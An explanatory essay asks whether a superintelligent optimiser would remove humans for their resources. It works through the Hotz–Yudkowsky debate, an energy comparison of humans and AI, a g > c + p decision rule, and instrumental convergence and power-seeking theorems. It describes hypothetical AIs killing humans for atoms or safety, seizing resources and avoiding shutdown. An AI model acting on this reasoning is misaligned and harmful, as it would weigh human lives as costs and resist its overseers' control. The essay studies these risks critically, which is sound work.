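# Would a more capable optimiser remove humans because they use resources inefficiently?

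## The claim, the reply and the terms they depend on

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that a system much more capable than humans would remove humans for using energy and matter inefficiently. They argue that human bodies, farms and cities hold resources that a better optimiser could get more out of. Doubters usually reply either that humans use such a minute share of the Sun's output that an AI would gain almost nothing by taking it, or that humans do not set out to exterminate other species for being inefficient. The dispute is hard to follow because people often use "efficient" and "remove" to mean different things.

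### The exchange between Hotz and Yudkowsky

On 15 August 2023 George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the dangers of AI for ninety minutes on YouTube, moderated by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Hotz is a programmer who became famous as a hacker. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has warned since the 2000s that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could kill everyone.

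About half an hour into their talk, Hotz and Yudkowsky came to Yudkowsky's best-known sentence, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else" (as Nate Soares quotes it in *But why would the AI kill us?*). Yudkowsky described several such uses, including energy. Hotz said that this sounded like a god. Yudkowsky disagreed, because a god would violate physics. Hotz then said that he would fight back, with other humans and with AI of his own, and that an AI looking for atoms would take easier ones first, such as Jupiter's.

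Later in the debate, Hotz granted that AIs might come back for humans once they had taken Jupiter and the other planets and enclosed the Sun in collectors. He reportedly put that about 1,000 years away. Patel asked why the delay should comfort anyone, and Hotz answered that it would all go slowly and was a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky objected that exponential growth does not work like that.

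Hotz's guess of 1,000 years depends heavily on the rate of growth. Everything humans have built weighs roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and Jupiter about 1.9 × 10²⁷, a gap of some 41 doublings. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), posted the day after the debate, Hotz, who blogs as geohot, gave the world economy a doubling time of 23 years. If the mass that industry handles doubled at that pace, it would match Jupiter's in a little over 900 years, which is close to his guess. But in the same post he looks forward to machines taking over the work and to an economy that doubles every two years. At that pace the 41 doublings would take about 80 years, roughly a human lifetime. Physical limits might well slow such growth long before it reached the scale of a planet, so neither figure is a forecast.

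How much fighting back would help depends on whether AIs would cooperate with one another, which the two men never settled. Hotz expects AIs to fight one another, which would leave humans with possible allies. Yudkowsky expects the strongest AIs to strike bargains that leave humans out, and he doubts any number of weaker AIs on the human side could make up the difference. In his post, Hotz reduces the disagreement to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both would prefer that neither did. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent AIs could find a way to cooperate in it, but Hotz disagrees.

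### Optimisers, and what they care about

An *optimiser* is a system that chooses actions by how far they advance some goal. A car's route planner is a simple example, since it compares routes by travel time and picks the fastest. An optimiser doesn't need feelings or consciousness.

An *indifferent optimiser* has a goal that gives no weight to whether humans live. A car's route planner is indifferent to hedgehogs in this sense, since it will not take a detour to hit one or add ten seconds to the journey to avoid one.

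A *misaligned AI* is an AI whose goals conflict with what its developers intended. A call-centre worker who is paid a bonus per call, and hangs up on anyone with a difficult problem, is misaligned in a similar way. Misalignment and indifference to humans can each occur without the other, though writers often treat them as the same thing. A misaligned AI might care about humans in some distorted way, for example by wanting to keep a few of them as a collection. A chess program is indifferent to human survival, yet it is exactly what its developers meant to build. Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms and Soares's post both concern indifference. Soares argues that an AI "truly indifferent to humanity" would destroy life on Earth, and leaves whether real AIs would be indifferent to a separate argument.

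### Two meanings of "inefficient"

In engineering, *technical efficiency* is useful output per unit of energy or matter, so it can't be measured until someone specifies the output. An electric kettle uses less energy than a saucepan on the hob to boil the same water, but it can't fry an egg. Likewise, the claim that humans are inefficient is incomplete until someone specifies what they are inefficient at.

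For an AI, the output is whatever its goal happens to be. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as expecting a mind that seeks "the best, most efficient way to fulfill strange alien purposes". By that measure humans would score badly at nearly everything, because nothing shaped them to serve those purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to stating the inefficiency claim in *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they write that "humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". This compares humans with whatever an AI could put in their place, and gives no figure for how much energy a human wastes.

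Hotz and Yudkowsky argued over one measure of efficiency, the energy that a brain uses to compute. They compared it with the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information at a given temperature. Hotz thinks that the brain runs close to this limit, because evolution selected so hard for efficiency, and that present silicon chips run 10 to 10,000 times above it. In the debate Yudkowsky put the brain about a million times above it. Resolving this disagreement would not by itself settle whether an optimiser would remove humans, because the comparison covers only computation, and even a brain at the limit would consist of atoms that have other uses.

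Those other uses are a matter of *opportunity cost*, which is what a resource would yield in the best use given up. A family that keeps a spare room for guests gives up the rent a lodger would pay, however efficiently it runs the room. Yudkowsky puts his own case in these terms in a question that the economist Bryan Caplan reproduced and answered (Caplan 2016). Yudkowsky imagines a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It does not hate you, but leaving you alive is an opportunity cost to it, because your atoms could become paperclips.

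The popular version of the argument, in which the AI removes humans for being wasteful, is weaker than the one Yudkowsky defends. His version would apply to anything that held useful resources, including a rock or a human who wasted nothing.

The last economic term is *marginal gain*, which is what an optimiser adds to its total by taking one more resource, minus what it gives up to take it. For example, a driver who crosses town for cheaper petrol gains only if the saving is more than the cost of the fuel burnt on the way, regardless of how much money the driver has in the bank.

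### The argument in steps

With these terms the claim comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. More resources would serve the optimiser's goal better.
2. Humans hold resources that the optimiser could put to better use.
3. Nothing outweighs what it would gain by taking them.
4. So the optimiser takes them.

Hotz did not dispute the foundations of step 1, and granted at the start of the debate that a highly intelligent system could have more or less any goal. Someone could still deny the step by imagining an AI that wants a fixed amount of something and stops once it has it, but neither of the usual replies depends on such an AI.

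The reply that humans use only a tiny share of resources is about size, so it bears on steps 2 and 3. Let *g* be what the human-held resources would yield to the optimiser, *c* what it would use up in taking them, and *T* everything it could otherwise have. The marginal gain from taking them is *g* − *c*. By leaving humans alive, the optimiser gives up a share (*g* − *c*)/*T* of its possible total, called the *loss from sparing*. People who point out that the Sun is enormous and humanity small are saying that *T* is vast next to *g*, so the loss from sparing is close to zero.

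Soares answers that an indifferent optimiser has no reason to consider the share. It only needs to check whether the biosphere, the living matter of the Earth, holds more energy than it takes to extract, meaning that *g* − *c* is above zero. It can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so it doesn't have to choose between them. On this view, Jupiter being easier to reach affects only the order in which an AI takes things. Hotz's promise to fight is a different objection, because resistance raises *c*, and a high enough *c* eliminates the gain.

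The share matters again if the optimiser is not completely indifferent to humans. If it attaches some small value *w* to human survival, it spares humans whenever *w* is greater than *g* − *c*, so a tiny *w* is enough when the gain is tiny. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes this argument in a comment under Soares's post. He guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by roughly one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, and he concludes that even tiny preferences about humans, in either direction, would matter more than that gain. Soares replied that he was writing only about AIs that do not care at all. They disagree less about the arithmetic than about how likely *w* is to be exactly zero. Soares expects that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

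So the tiny share of resources at stake defeats the argument only if the losses from taking them would cancel the gain, or if a reason to spare humans would outweigh it. Hotz is not alone in leaving this out. In the *Transcript* of a question session that Yudkowsky held with the podcast Bankless, a host relays a listener's question about why an AI could not just leave the Earth, go somewhere more interesting and let humans be. Even if it could, one would still need a reason why it should leave the Earth untouched on its way out.

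The reply from other species is instead an objection to the inference from step 2 to step 4. Humans are better than beetles at turning energy into most things that humans value, yet they have no programme to clear the world of beetles. If using resources less well were enough to bring about removal, we would expect such programmes to be common. What the comparison shows depends on why humans hold back. They may like some animals, find that taking their resources requires too much effort, or not know how to make anything better from their bodies. Soares gives the last explanation for cows, and adds that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived. If he is right about cows, they are safe only until someone learns to make better use of what they are made of. Affection could protect an animal even after that, but an indifferent optimiser would have no affection for humans.

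### Four outcomes

Step 4 is that the optimiser takes the resources, which leaves open what happens to the people. The loose phrase "getting rid of humans" covers four outcomes, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The optimiser might *kill humans on purpose*, as a means to something else. This would include taking bodies apart for their atoms and killing people to be safe from them. The safety motive doesn't depend on a shortage of atoms, so it could apply even if the optimiser had all of Jupiter to use. In the debate, Hotz said that removing humans would not be his first thought if he were a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought it would be the first move, because humans who have built one superintelligence can build another.

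Humans might instead *die as a by-product*, when the optimiser has no use for the people themselves but takes or spoils something they need. Soares gives the example of an AI that encloses the Sun, causing the Earth to freeze. Christiano finds it more plausible that fast industrial growth would wreck the climate first. In both cases, what people lose is much larger than the food and fuel they consume, so the amount they consume, however small, is not the relevant measure.

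Humans might be *pushed out of work or land* and go on living. The stock example is horses after the car, and another is a people that settlers drive onto poorer land. Those pushed out could still die if they were left with too little to live on. Prices and wages alone can push humans out, without violence or anyone deciding to harm them.

Or the optimiser might *leave humans alone*, which is what Hotz predicts for the period that matters to him. The phrase covers a range of outcomes. At one end, people keep the Earth much as it is and lose only the rest of the universe. Soares agrees that it would be wrong to say humanity had died if it were merely confined to the solar system and held forever at a low level of technology, though he thinks this outcome unlikely. Leaving humans alone may also take some effort. An AI that goes to Jupiter and stops there can spare the Earth by doing nothing,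 but one that builds around the Sun has to let some sunlight reach the Earth.

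## How much energy and matter humans use, and how efficiently

A human body runs on about 100 watts, about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb. Eight billion bodies therefore use about 800 gigawatts, or 800 billion watts. Both figures appear in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

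People also use fuel and electricity, which supply about 24 times as much energy as their bodies burn. The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules (600 × 10¹⁸ joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts), or 2.4 kilowatts a person.

The figures for the Sun follow from one measurement. Above the atmosphere, each square metre that faces the Sun at the Earth's distance receives about 1,361 watts. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with the planet's own radius *R*, 6,371 kilometres, so it receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so its whole output passes through a sphere whose radius is the distance *d* from the Sun to the Earth, about 149.6 million kilometres. That gives an output of about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The Earth's share is the area of the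 disc divided by the area of the sphere:

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is one part in 2.2 billion, like one second in 70 years. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the same ratio, but the percentage printed beside it, 0.0000045%, is a hundred times too large.

| Quantity | Power in watts | Share of sunlight reaching Earth | Share of the Sun's output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human body | 100 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ | If Anyone Builds It |
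| 8 billion bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | If Anyone Builds It |
| World energy supply, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Energy Institute, converted to watts |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,361 W/m² × πR² |
| The Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁹ | 1 | 1,361 W/m² × 4πd² |

Civilisation runs on about one part in 9,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and one part in 20 trillion of what the Sun gives off, so human energy use is negligible next to the Sun's output, at least for now. World energy demand has grown sixfold in 75 years, according to the Energy Institute, which means it doubled about every 29 years. At that pace, in under 400 years it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth, although the waste heat would cause serious trouble long before then.

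### Land and plant growth

Humanity's share of the Earth's mass is also small. Everything people have built makes up about one part in five billion of it, and human bodies add almost nothing.

In *Climate Change and Land* (2019), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that human use directly affects more than 70% of the world's ice-free land. It also estimated that people take between a quarter and a third of what land plants could grow in a year and use it for food, animal feed, timber, fibre and fuel. By this measure, humans are one of the largest users of resources on the planet.

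Humans can take so much of the plant growth and so little of the sunlight because most crops turn well under 1% of the sunlight that falls on them into plant matter. Producing a modest amount of food energy therefore takes a lot of land. The world's cropland, not counting pasture, covers roughly 16 million square kilometres. If each square metre receives about 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night, the total is about 3,000 terawatts. That is about 4,000 times the power human bodies use, and nearly 2% of all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

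*If Anyone Builds It* puts the power needed to keep 8 billion humans alive at 800 gigawatts, but this counts only the energy people digest. Growing their food with current farming takes thousands of times as much sunlight. Making food without fields might bring the total much closer to 800 gigawatts, but nobody can yet do that for 8 billion people.

### What Altman said about training a human

Humans waste most of the energy they use, in the ordinary engineering sense. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's review, the think tank Ember writes that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat. But most of that loss happens in engines, boilers and power stations, and better machines would reduce it. Ember adds that an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a car with a combustion engine. A driver who switches to an electric car can therefore make the same trips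 with less energy.

Testing the claim that AI would be more efficient than humans requires comparing a person and an AI doing the same work. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made such a comparison on 20 February 2026, at an event The Indian Express hosted in New Delhi during the India AI Impact Summit. *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that Anant Goenka of The Indian Express had asked him about claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several smartphone charges.

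*Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman called it fair to ask about AI's energy use and said the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power. He complained that people compare the energy for training a model with the energy a human spends on answering one question. "But it also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, as well as the 100 billion people who had lived and learned before. He thought it was fairer to compare the energy a human needs to answer a question with the energy ChatGPT needs once its model is trained, and that AI had probably already caught up on that measure.

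Some critics objected to comparing people with machines at all, including Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the software company Zoho, who wrote that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings. A columnist argued in The Irish Times' *Sam Altman’s AI comments reveal a distinctly anti-human world view* that if AI really is more resource-efficient, it makes sense to put it first economically, and that this is the logic of unfettered capitalism. But Altman was comparing energy per answer to defend his industry's electricity use. He did not argue for putting AI first or replacing anyone.

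TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient* accuses him of counting a person's whole life but leaving out the training of the model. He may have mentioned the 20 years only to show that a comparison should count training energy for both humans and models or for neither, and then left both out. If the comparison includes the energy used by evolution, it should count that for both too, since language models learn from text that humans wrote.

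### Raising a person and training a model

A human body running at 100 watts uses about 17.5 megawatt-hours by the age of 20. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (2024), Tomlinson, Black and colleagues give 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and 433 for BLOOM, an open model of 2022. Training GPT-3 therefore took about as much energy as 73 people's bodies use in their first 20 years, and training BLOOM about as much as 25 people's. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, estimates that 25 years of human life use about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Developers now train with much more computation than they used for GPT-3 or BLOOM, so the difference between the energy used to train a leading model and the energy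 a person uses is probably larger today.

But raising a child takes more energy than the food alone. At the world average of 2.4 kilowatts per person, 20 years of energy use comes to about 420 megawatt-hours, nearly the same as training BLOOM. Americans use around 9 kilowatts each, which comes to almost 1,600 megawatt-hours over the same period, more than training GPT-3. These averages include a share of the energy used by steelworks and airports, so they probably overstate how much raising a child adds. Even so, including homes, schools and transport reverses the food-only result for both of these older models.

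The amount of work that training makes possible also matters. An upbringing produces one person, while a developer can run many copies of a trained model at once. Tomlinson and colleagues assumed that OpenAI retrained ChatGPT every month and answered 10 million queries a day. On those assumptions, GPT-3's training adds about 4.3 watt-hours to each query. If a person works 80,000 hours over a career, the 17.5 megawatt-hours used in their upbringing add about 220 watt-hours to each hour of work, on top of the 100 watt-hours their body uses during that hour.

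### Energy per answer

Altman's comparison leaves out training. In June 2025 he put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. A human body uses that much energy in 12 seconds, and the brain alone, at about 20 watts, uses it in about a minute. If his figure is right, the average query uses less energy than a person's brain does on any answer that takes longer than about a minute. Most people would need longer than that to write even a short email.

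Averages and medians hide the most energy-intensive requests. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) models how Australian universities use AI, drawing requests from a wide range of lengths and types instead of assuming a typical one. In the model, the most energy-intensive 10% of requests account for about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts users type would underestimate the total by a factor of about 3.4, partly because one prompt can set off several further calls to the model. The central estimate for a university with 20,000 students is 17.3 megawatt-hours a year, with a range of 3.1 to 47.1. One human body uses about 17.3 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. The paper's figures are modelled because AI companies publish little about how they run their systems.

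At the high end, *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a paper on cutting the carbon emissions of AI agents, cites an estimate that one long GPT-5 prompt with a high level of reasoning uses 33.8 watt-hours. A human body uses that much in 20 minutes. A phone battery holds around 15 watt-hours, so the claim that a query uses as much energy as several smartphone charges is badly wrong for an average query but roughly right for one like this.

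### Energy per word and per correct answer

Olin-Ammentorp divided the brain's 20 watts by the speed at which people talk, about 200 words a minute, and got 6 joules per word. He found that 12 language models running on standard data-centre chips used clearly less energy per word, according to published measurements. People write more slowly than they talk. At the 300 words an hour that Tomlinson and colleagues assume for an author, the brain uses 240 joules per word, 40 times the figure for talking.

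The models' advantage depends on *batching*, which means answering many users' requests together. A chip uses a lot of energy to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and batching divides that energy among all the requests. In Olin-Ammentorp's simple model, each word fragment takes *m* + *k*/*b* of energy, where *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *k* is the shared energy for fetching the parameters, and *m* is the extra energy for one more request. With a single user, *b* is 1, so each fragment takes the full *m* + *k*. A brain answers one person at a time without losing efficiency in this way.

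Olin-Ammentorp also compared how much energy brains and chips use per operation, which bears on the argument between Hotz and Yudkowsky. He estimates that the brain performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips he looked at fall below the lower figure, though some that work with less precise numbers reach it. That puts the gap between silicon and the brain closer to the bottom of Hotz's range than the top. But the comparison treats one signal across a synapse as equal to one multiplication on a chip, which Olin-Ammentorp calls reductive. It also doesn't show how close either comes to the Landauer limit.

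Words are a poor measure of output because they can be wrong. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured the electricity that graphics chips drew while 86 openly available models worked through seven sets of test problems. One set came from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school pupils. Among the models that scored above 80% on it, a correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours, depending on the model and hardware.

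The contest gives pupils three hours for 15 questions, during which a human body uses 300 watt-hours. A pupil who gets everything right spends 20 watt-hours per correct answer, and one who gets five right spends 60. For the brain alone, the figures are 4 and 12. Yang and Armour's measurements exclude cooling and the rest of the computer, and they note that Google's total is about 1.7 times what its AI chips use. Adjusting for that, the models use roughly 2.6 to 85 watt-hours per correct answer. The most efficient model uses less than the perfect pupil's brain, and the least efficient uses more than the whole body of the pupil who got five right. The best and worst models differ by a factor of 33, compared with a factor of three between the two pupils. Letting a model reason at length before it answers raised its energy use about 3.7 times on average.

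### Retries, checking and the rest of a person's life

Most paid work, unlike school problems, has no known answers. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports results on five tasks for each of a range of occupations, including a figure in hours per megajoule. If this means the hours of human work that AI can do with a megajoule, the break-even point is 2.8, because a 100-watt human body uses a megajoule in 2.8 hours. On that reading, the AI uses less energy than a person for editors' work (10.5) but more for lawyers' (1.5) and financial managers' (0.33). The AI won or tied on 80% of the editors' tasks but on only 40% of the financial managers'. Five tasks are far too few to rank occupations, but results this varied make it doubtful that either AI or humans are more efficient at work in general.

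*Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) argues for measuring AI by the energy it uses per goal achieved, because failed attempts also use energy. A system that finished every job but got them all wrong would have a valid figure for energy per completed job, but its energy per success would be undefined.

Checking an AI's work can use more energy than running the AI. Suppose a person uses 100 watts and takes *H* hours to do a task alone, for a total of 100*H* watt-hours. An AI attempt uses *E* watt-hours, succeeds with probability *p*, and takes a person *h* hours to check. If attempts are independent, the average energy per success is (*E* + 100*h*)/*p* watt-hours. For example, suppose a report takes a person an hour to write, half of the AI's drafts are usable, and each draft takes half an hour to check. Checking then uses an average of 100 watt-hours per usable draft, as much as writing the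 report, so the AI saves no energy however little electricity it uses.

The biggest choice in comparing humans with AI is how much of a person's life to count. Tomlinson and colleagues, who measured carbon emissions and not energy, found that AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less than a human for each page of text. They took a person's total yearly emissions and assigned each page the share for the 50 minutes it takes to write. On that basis, writing a page emits about 1,400 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for an American and 180 for someone in India, compared with 2.2 for ChatGPT. The calculation assumes both people write at the same speed, so their figures differ only because their total yearly emissions do.

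An American who has ChatGPT write the page still eats, heats a home and drives, so almost all of the 1,400 grams of emissions continue. The main saving is the roughly 27 grams from running a laptop for 50 minutes. On that basis ChatGPT still emits less, but by a factor of 12 instead of more than 600. Tomlinson and colleagues also note that, by their method, the minute a user spends writing a prompt and waiting accounts for 30 grams, far more than the AI itself. They did not count revision, and if the AI's page needed 50 minutes more of it than the human's, the whole saving would disappear.

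Whether humans are less efficient than AI therefore depends on the task and on what one counts. Someone who wants to reduce the emissions from writing would be wrong to count all the emissions from a person's life, because the person will go on living either way. An optimiser deciding whether to keep humans at all would be right to count everything they use, since removing them would free all of it. But it would then also have to count everything those people do for its goal, not just the pages they write.

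## When taking resources from humans pays an indifferent optimiser

Whether removing humans is worthwhile for an optimiser depends on three amounts. As before, *g* is what the human-held resources would yield to it, and *c* is what it would use up in taking them. The third amount, *p*, is what humans would contribute to its goal if they kept the resources. An indifferent optimiser takes the resources when

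*g* > *c* + *p*

A landlord considering whether to evict a tenant makes a similar calculation. Eviction pays if the new use of the flat would bring in more than the current rent plus the cost of getting the tenant out, regardless of how well the tenant cooks.

### An example with invented numbers

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. Suppose humans hold 1,000 units of energy and the AI could calculate 10 digits with each unit, so *g* is 10,000 digits. To take that energy, the AI would have to use enough of its own energy to calculate 2,000 digits. If humans kept their energy, they would calculate 1,000 digits for the AI. By taking it, the AI gains 10,000 − 2,000 − 1,000 = 7,000 digits. Each of the other rows in the table changes one thing.

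| Case | *g* | *c* | *p* | Everything else the AI could have (*T*) | Gain from taking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 7,000 | Takes |
| Humans farm and heat homes ten times as efficiently | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 7,000 | Takes |
| Humans calculate digits nine times as efficiently | 10,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 1 million | −1,000 | Leaves |
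| The AI's supply is a million times larger | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 trillion | 7,000 | Takes |
| Humans are harder to dislodge | 10,000 | 9,500 | 1,000 | 1 million | −500 | Leaves |

Better farming and heating produce no digits, so they make humans no safer. Calculating nine times as many digits does protect them. The AI would still get slightly more digits from the energy than humans do, but the difference is too small to make up for the resources it would use to take that energy.

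Being useful may not protect humans for long, because *g* is the yield of the best use the optimiser can find, which could be building something that does their work better. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to take people apart once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

Efficiency at other things could help humans if they used it to hold less. If they got by on 100 units, *g* would fall to 1,000 digits, and an AI that had to give up 2,000 digits to take the energy would leave it. A holding can therefore be too small to be worth taking, but only compared with what the AI would give up to take it, because the rule doesn't include the optimiser's total, *T*.

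Bostrom expects a superintelligence to seek more efficient ways to turn inputs into outputs that it values. This would give it a reason to improve its own machines, but not to correct waste elsewhere unless it could use what it saved.

### Why a large supply does not protect a small holding

When the AI's supply grows a million times larger, its gain from taking the humans' energy falls from 0.7% of its total to 0.0000007%. But the gain is still 7,000 digits, so an AI that maximises digits still has a reason to take the energy. This is why Soares asks whether the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to extract, rather than whether the Sun holds more than the biosphere. He adds that even a little extra energy could speed up an AI's work, letting its probes reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them too far away.

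Yudkowsky illustrated the point with money in a 2024 Twitter thread, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines a superintelligence building a shell of collectors around the Sun. If it left a hole for the Earth's sunlight, it would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same share of the $170 billion that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had at the time is $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it.

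Rich people do give money away, and Yudkowsky doesn't deny that Arnault has done some good. He claims that Arnault won't spend $77 on a particular goal that doesn't interest him. Even if Arnault gave away his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about two billion gifts, and there are far more possible things than that to spend it on. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that you could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you probably don't.

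For someone with $170,000, the same share would be less than a hundredth of a cent. Nobody would chase that, because it would take more effort than it is worth, so here too *c* is larger than *g*. An optimiser that could send a machine to collect it with almost no effort would have less reason to ignore it.

Yudkowsky uses the comparison only against the inference that superintelligences would leave humans alone, even if nobody had aligned them, because the Solar System is large. He doesn't present it as evidence that an AI would be indifferent, which he argues separately. He also says that an AI that did care about humans wouldn't need a large Solar System to spare them, since human bodies run on a small fraction of the sunlight falling on the Earth.

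Size matters a great deal in an intermediate case, where an AI might be willing to give up a fixed share of its total for humans, as some people give away 1% of their income. If that share were a millionth, it would give up one digit when its total was a million, and a million digits when its total was a trillion. The second amount is far more than the 7,000 digits it would lose by sparing them. The Arnault comparison doesn't rule this out, because such an AI is not indifferent.

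Wealth could also protect humans by giving an indifferent optimiser more to lose. Suppose taking their energy carried a one-in-100-million chance of losing everything. With a trillion digits at stake, the AI would lose 10,000 digits on average, more than the 7,000 it stood to gain. But an AI that rich would probably be hard to hurt. In his comment under Soares's post, Christiano guesses that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use few resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion. At one in a billion, the average loss would be only 1,000 digits, and the AI would again gain more than it lost by taking the energy.

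### Do most goals call for more resources?

An AI whose goal is to compute as many digits as possible can always use more energy. The argument applies to AIs in general only if the same is true of most goals they might have.

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in two 2008 papers that advanced AI systems would acquire resources, protect themselves and improve themselves unless someone explicitly counteracted these tendencies, which he called "basic drives". Bostrom accepts the idea but finds the word "drive" misleading, because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom instead calls such things *instrumental* goals, which an agent pursues because they help with its final goals, the ones it has for their own sake. In his *instrumental convergence thesis*, he argues that some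 instrumental goals would help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Resources are one of Bostrom's examples. With mature technology, an AI could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including computers, spare copies of itself and defences. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to plan better for the planet and guard it. Bostrom also expects taking resources to require less effort as technology improves. An AI that could build a self-copying space probe might have to launch only one successfully to colonise a large part of the observable universe. In the rule, *c* would then be so small that even a small *g* would exceed it. He makes exceptions for AIs that lack the technology to use distant matter with little effort, and for those whose rivals may already have claimed everything within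 reach.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Alexander Turner and colleagues looked for a mathematical version of this claim in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their model and then criticises it. An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward one step later counts γ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is less than 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

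Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is the average over the sets of rewards the agent might have. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state therefore has high power if an agent could do well from there under many different goals.

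According to the theorem, states with more options tend to have more power, and agents tend to do best by moving towards them. Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left one leads to permanent shutdown and the right one to three rooms, and the agent can stay for good in whichever room it picks. Each of the four endings has a different reward, and nothing that happens on the way counts. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards, and in 18 of them the highest is behind the right-hand door. So three-quarters of these goals give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, though none of them rewards survival itself.

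Turner and colleagues prove this more generally. Suppose one action's options include a relabelled copy of another's, and the agent can reach each action's options only by taking that action. Then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first action as favour the second, whatever the value of γ.

The model does not represent energy or humans. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, when the discount factor γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. The claim that an optimiser would take resources from humans depends on this conjecture, and Thorstad finds no extended argument for it in their paper.

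### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad also doubts that counting goals in this way can predict what an agent will do. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep. If the left-hand door led to 100 such rooms, it would be the best choice for 100 out of every 103 goals. Either most AIs would then choose Dreamland, which would be an easy way to make them safe, or they would notice that the rooms are all much the same, and the number of options would be a poor guide to their choice. Thorstad adds that having three ways to harm an old lady, by robbery, blackmail or murder, doesn't make a person more likely to harm her.

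In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow draws an agent's desires at random and asks which choices they would favour. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires, and having more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. In a single decision between any two actions, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other.

Part of this result comes from how Gallow samples the agent's desires. They cover whole histories of the world, including what the agent does, so an agent is as likely to want energy left alone as to want it used. Also, when an agent makes only one decision, there is no later stage at which extra energy could help. His result therefore counts against predicting that an AI will gather resources when we know nothing about its goals, but not when we know it wants digits.

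Gallow's other objection, which would apply even to an AI whose goal we knew, is that something can be useful to have and still not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he probably won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. The decision rule allows for this, since *g* can be large and still be less than *c* + *p*. Gallow also imagines an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to repurpose your atoms on the way to the shop, because that would delay the milk.

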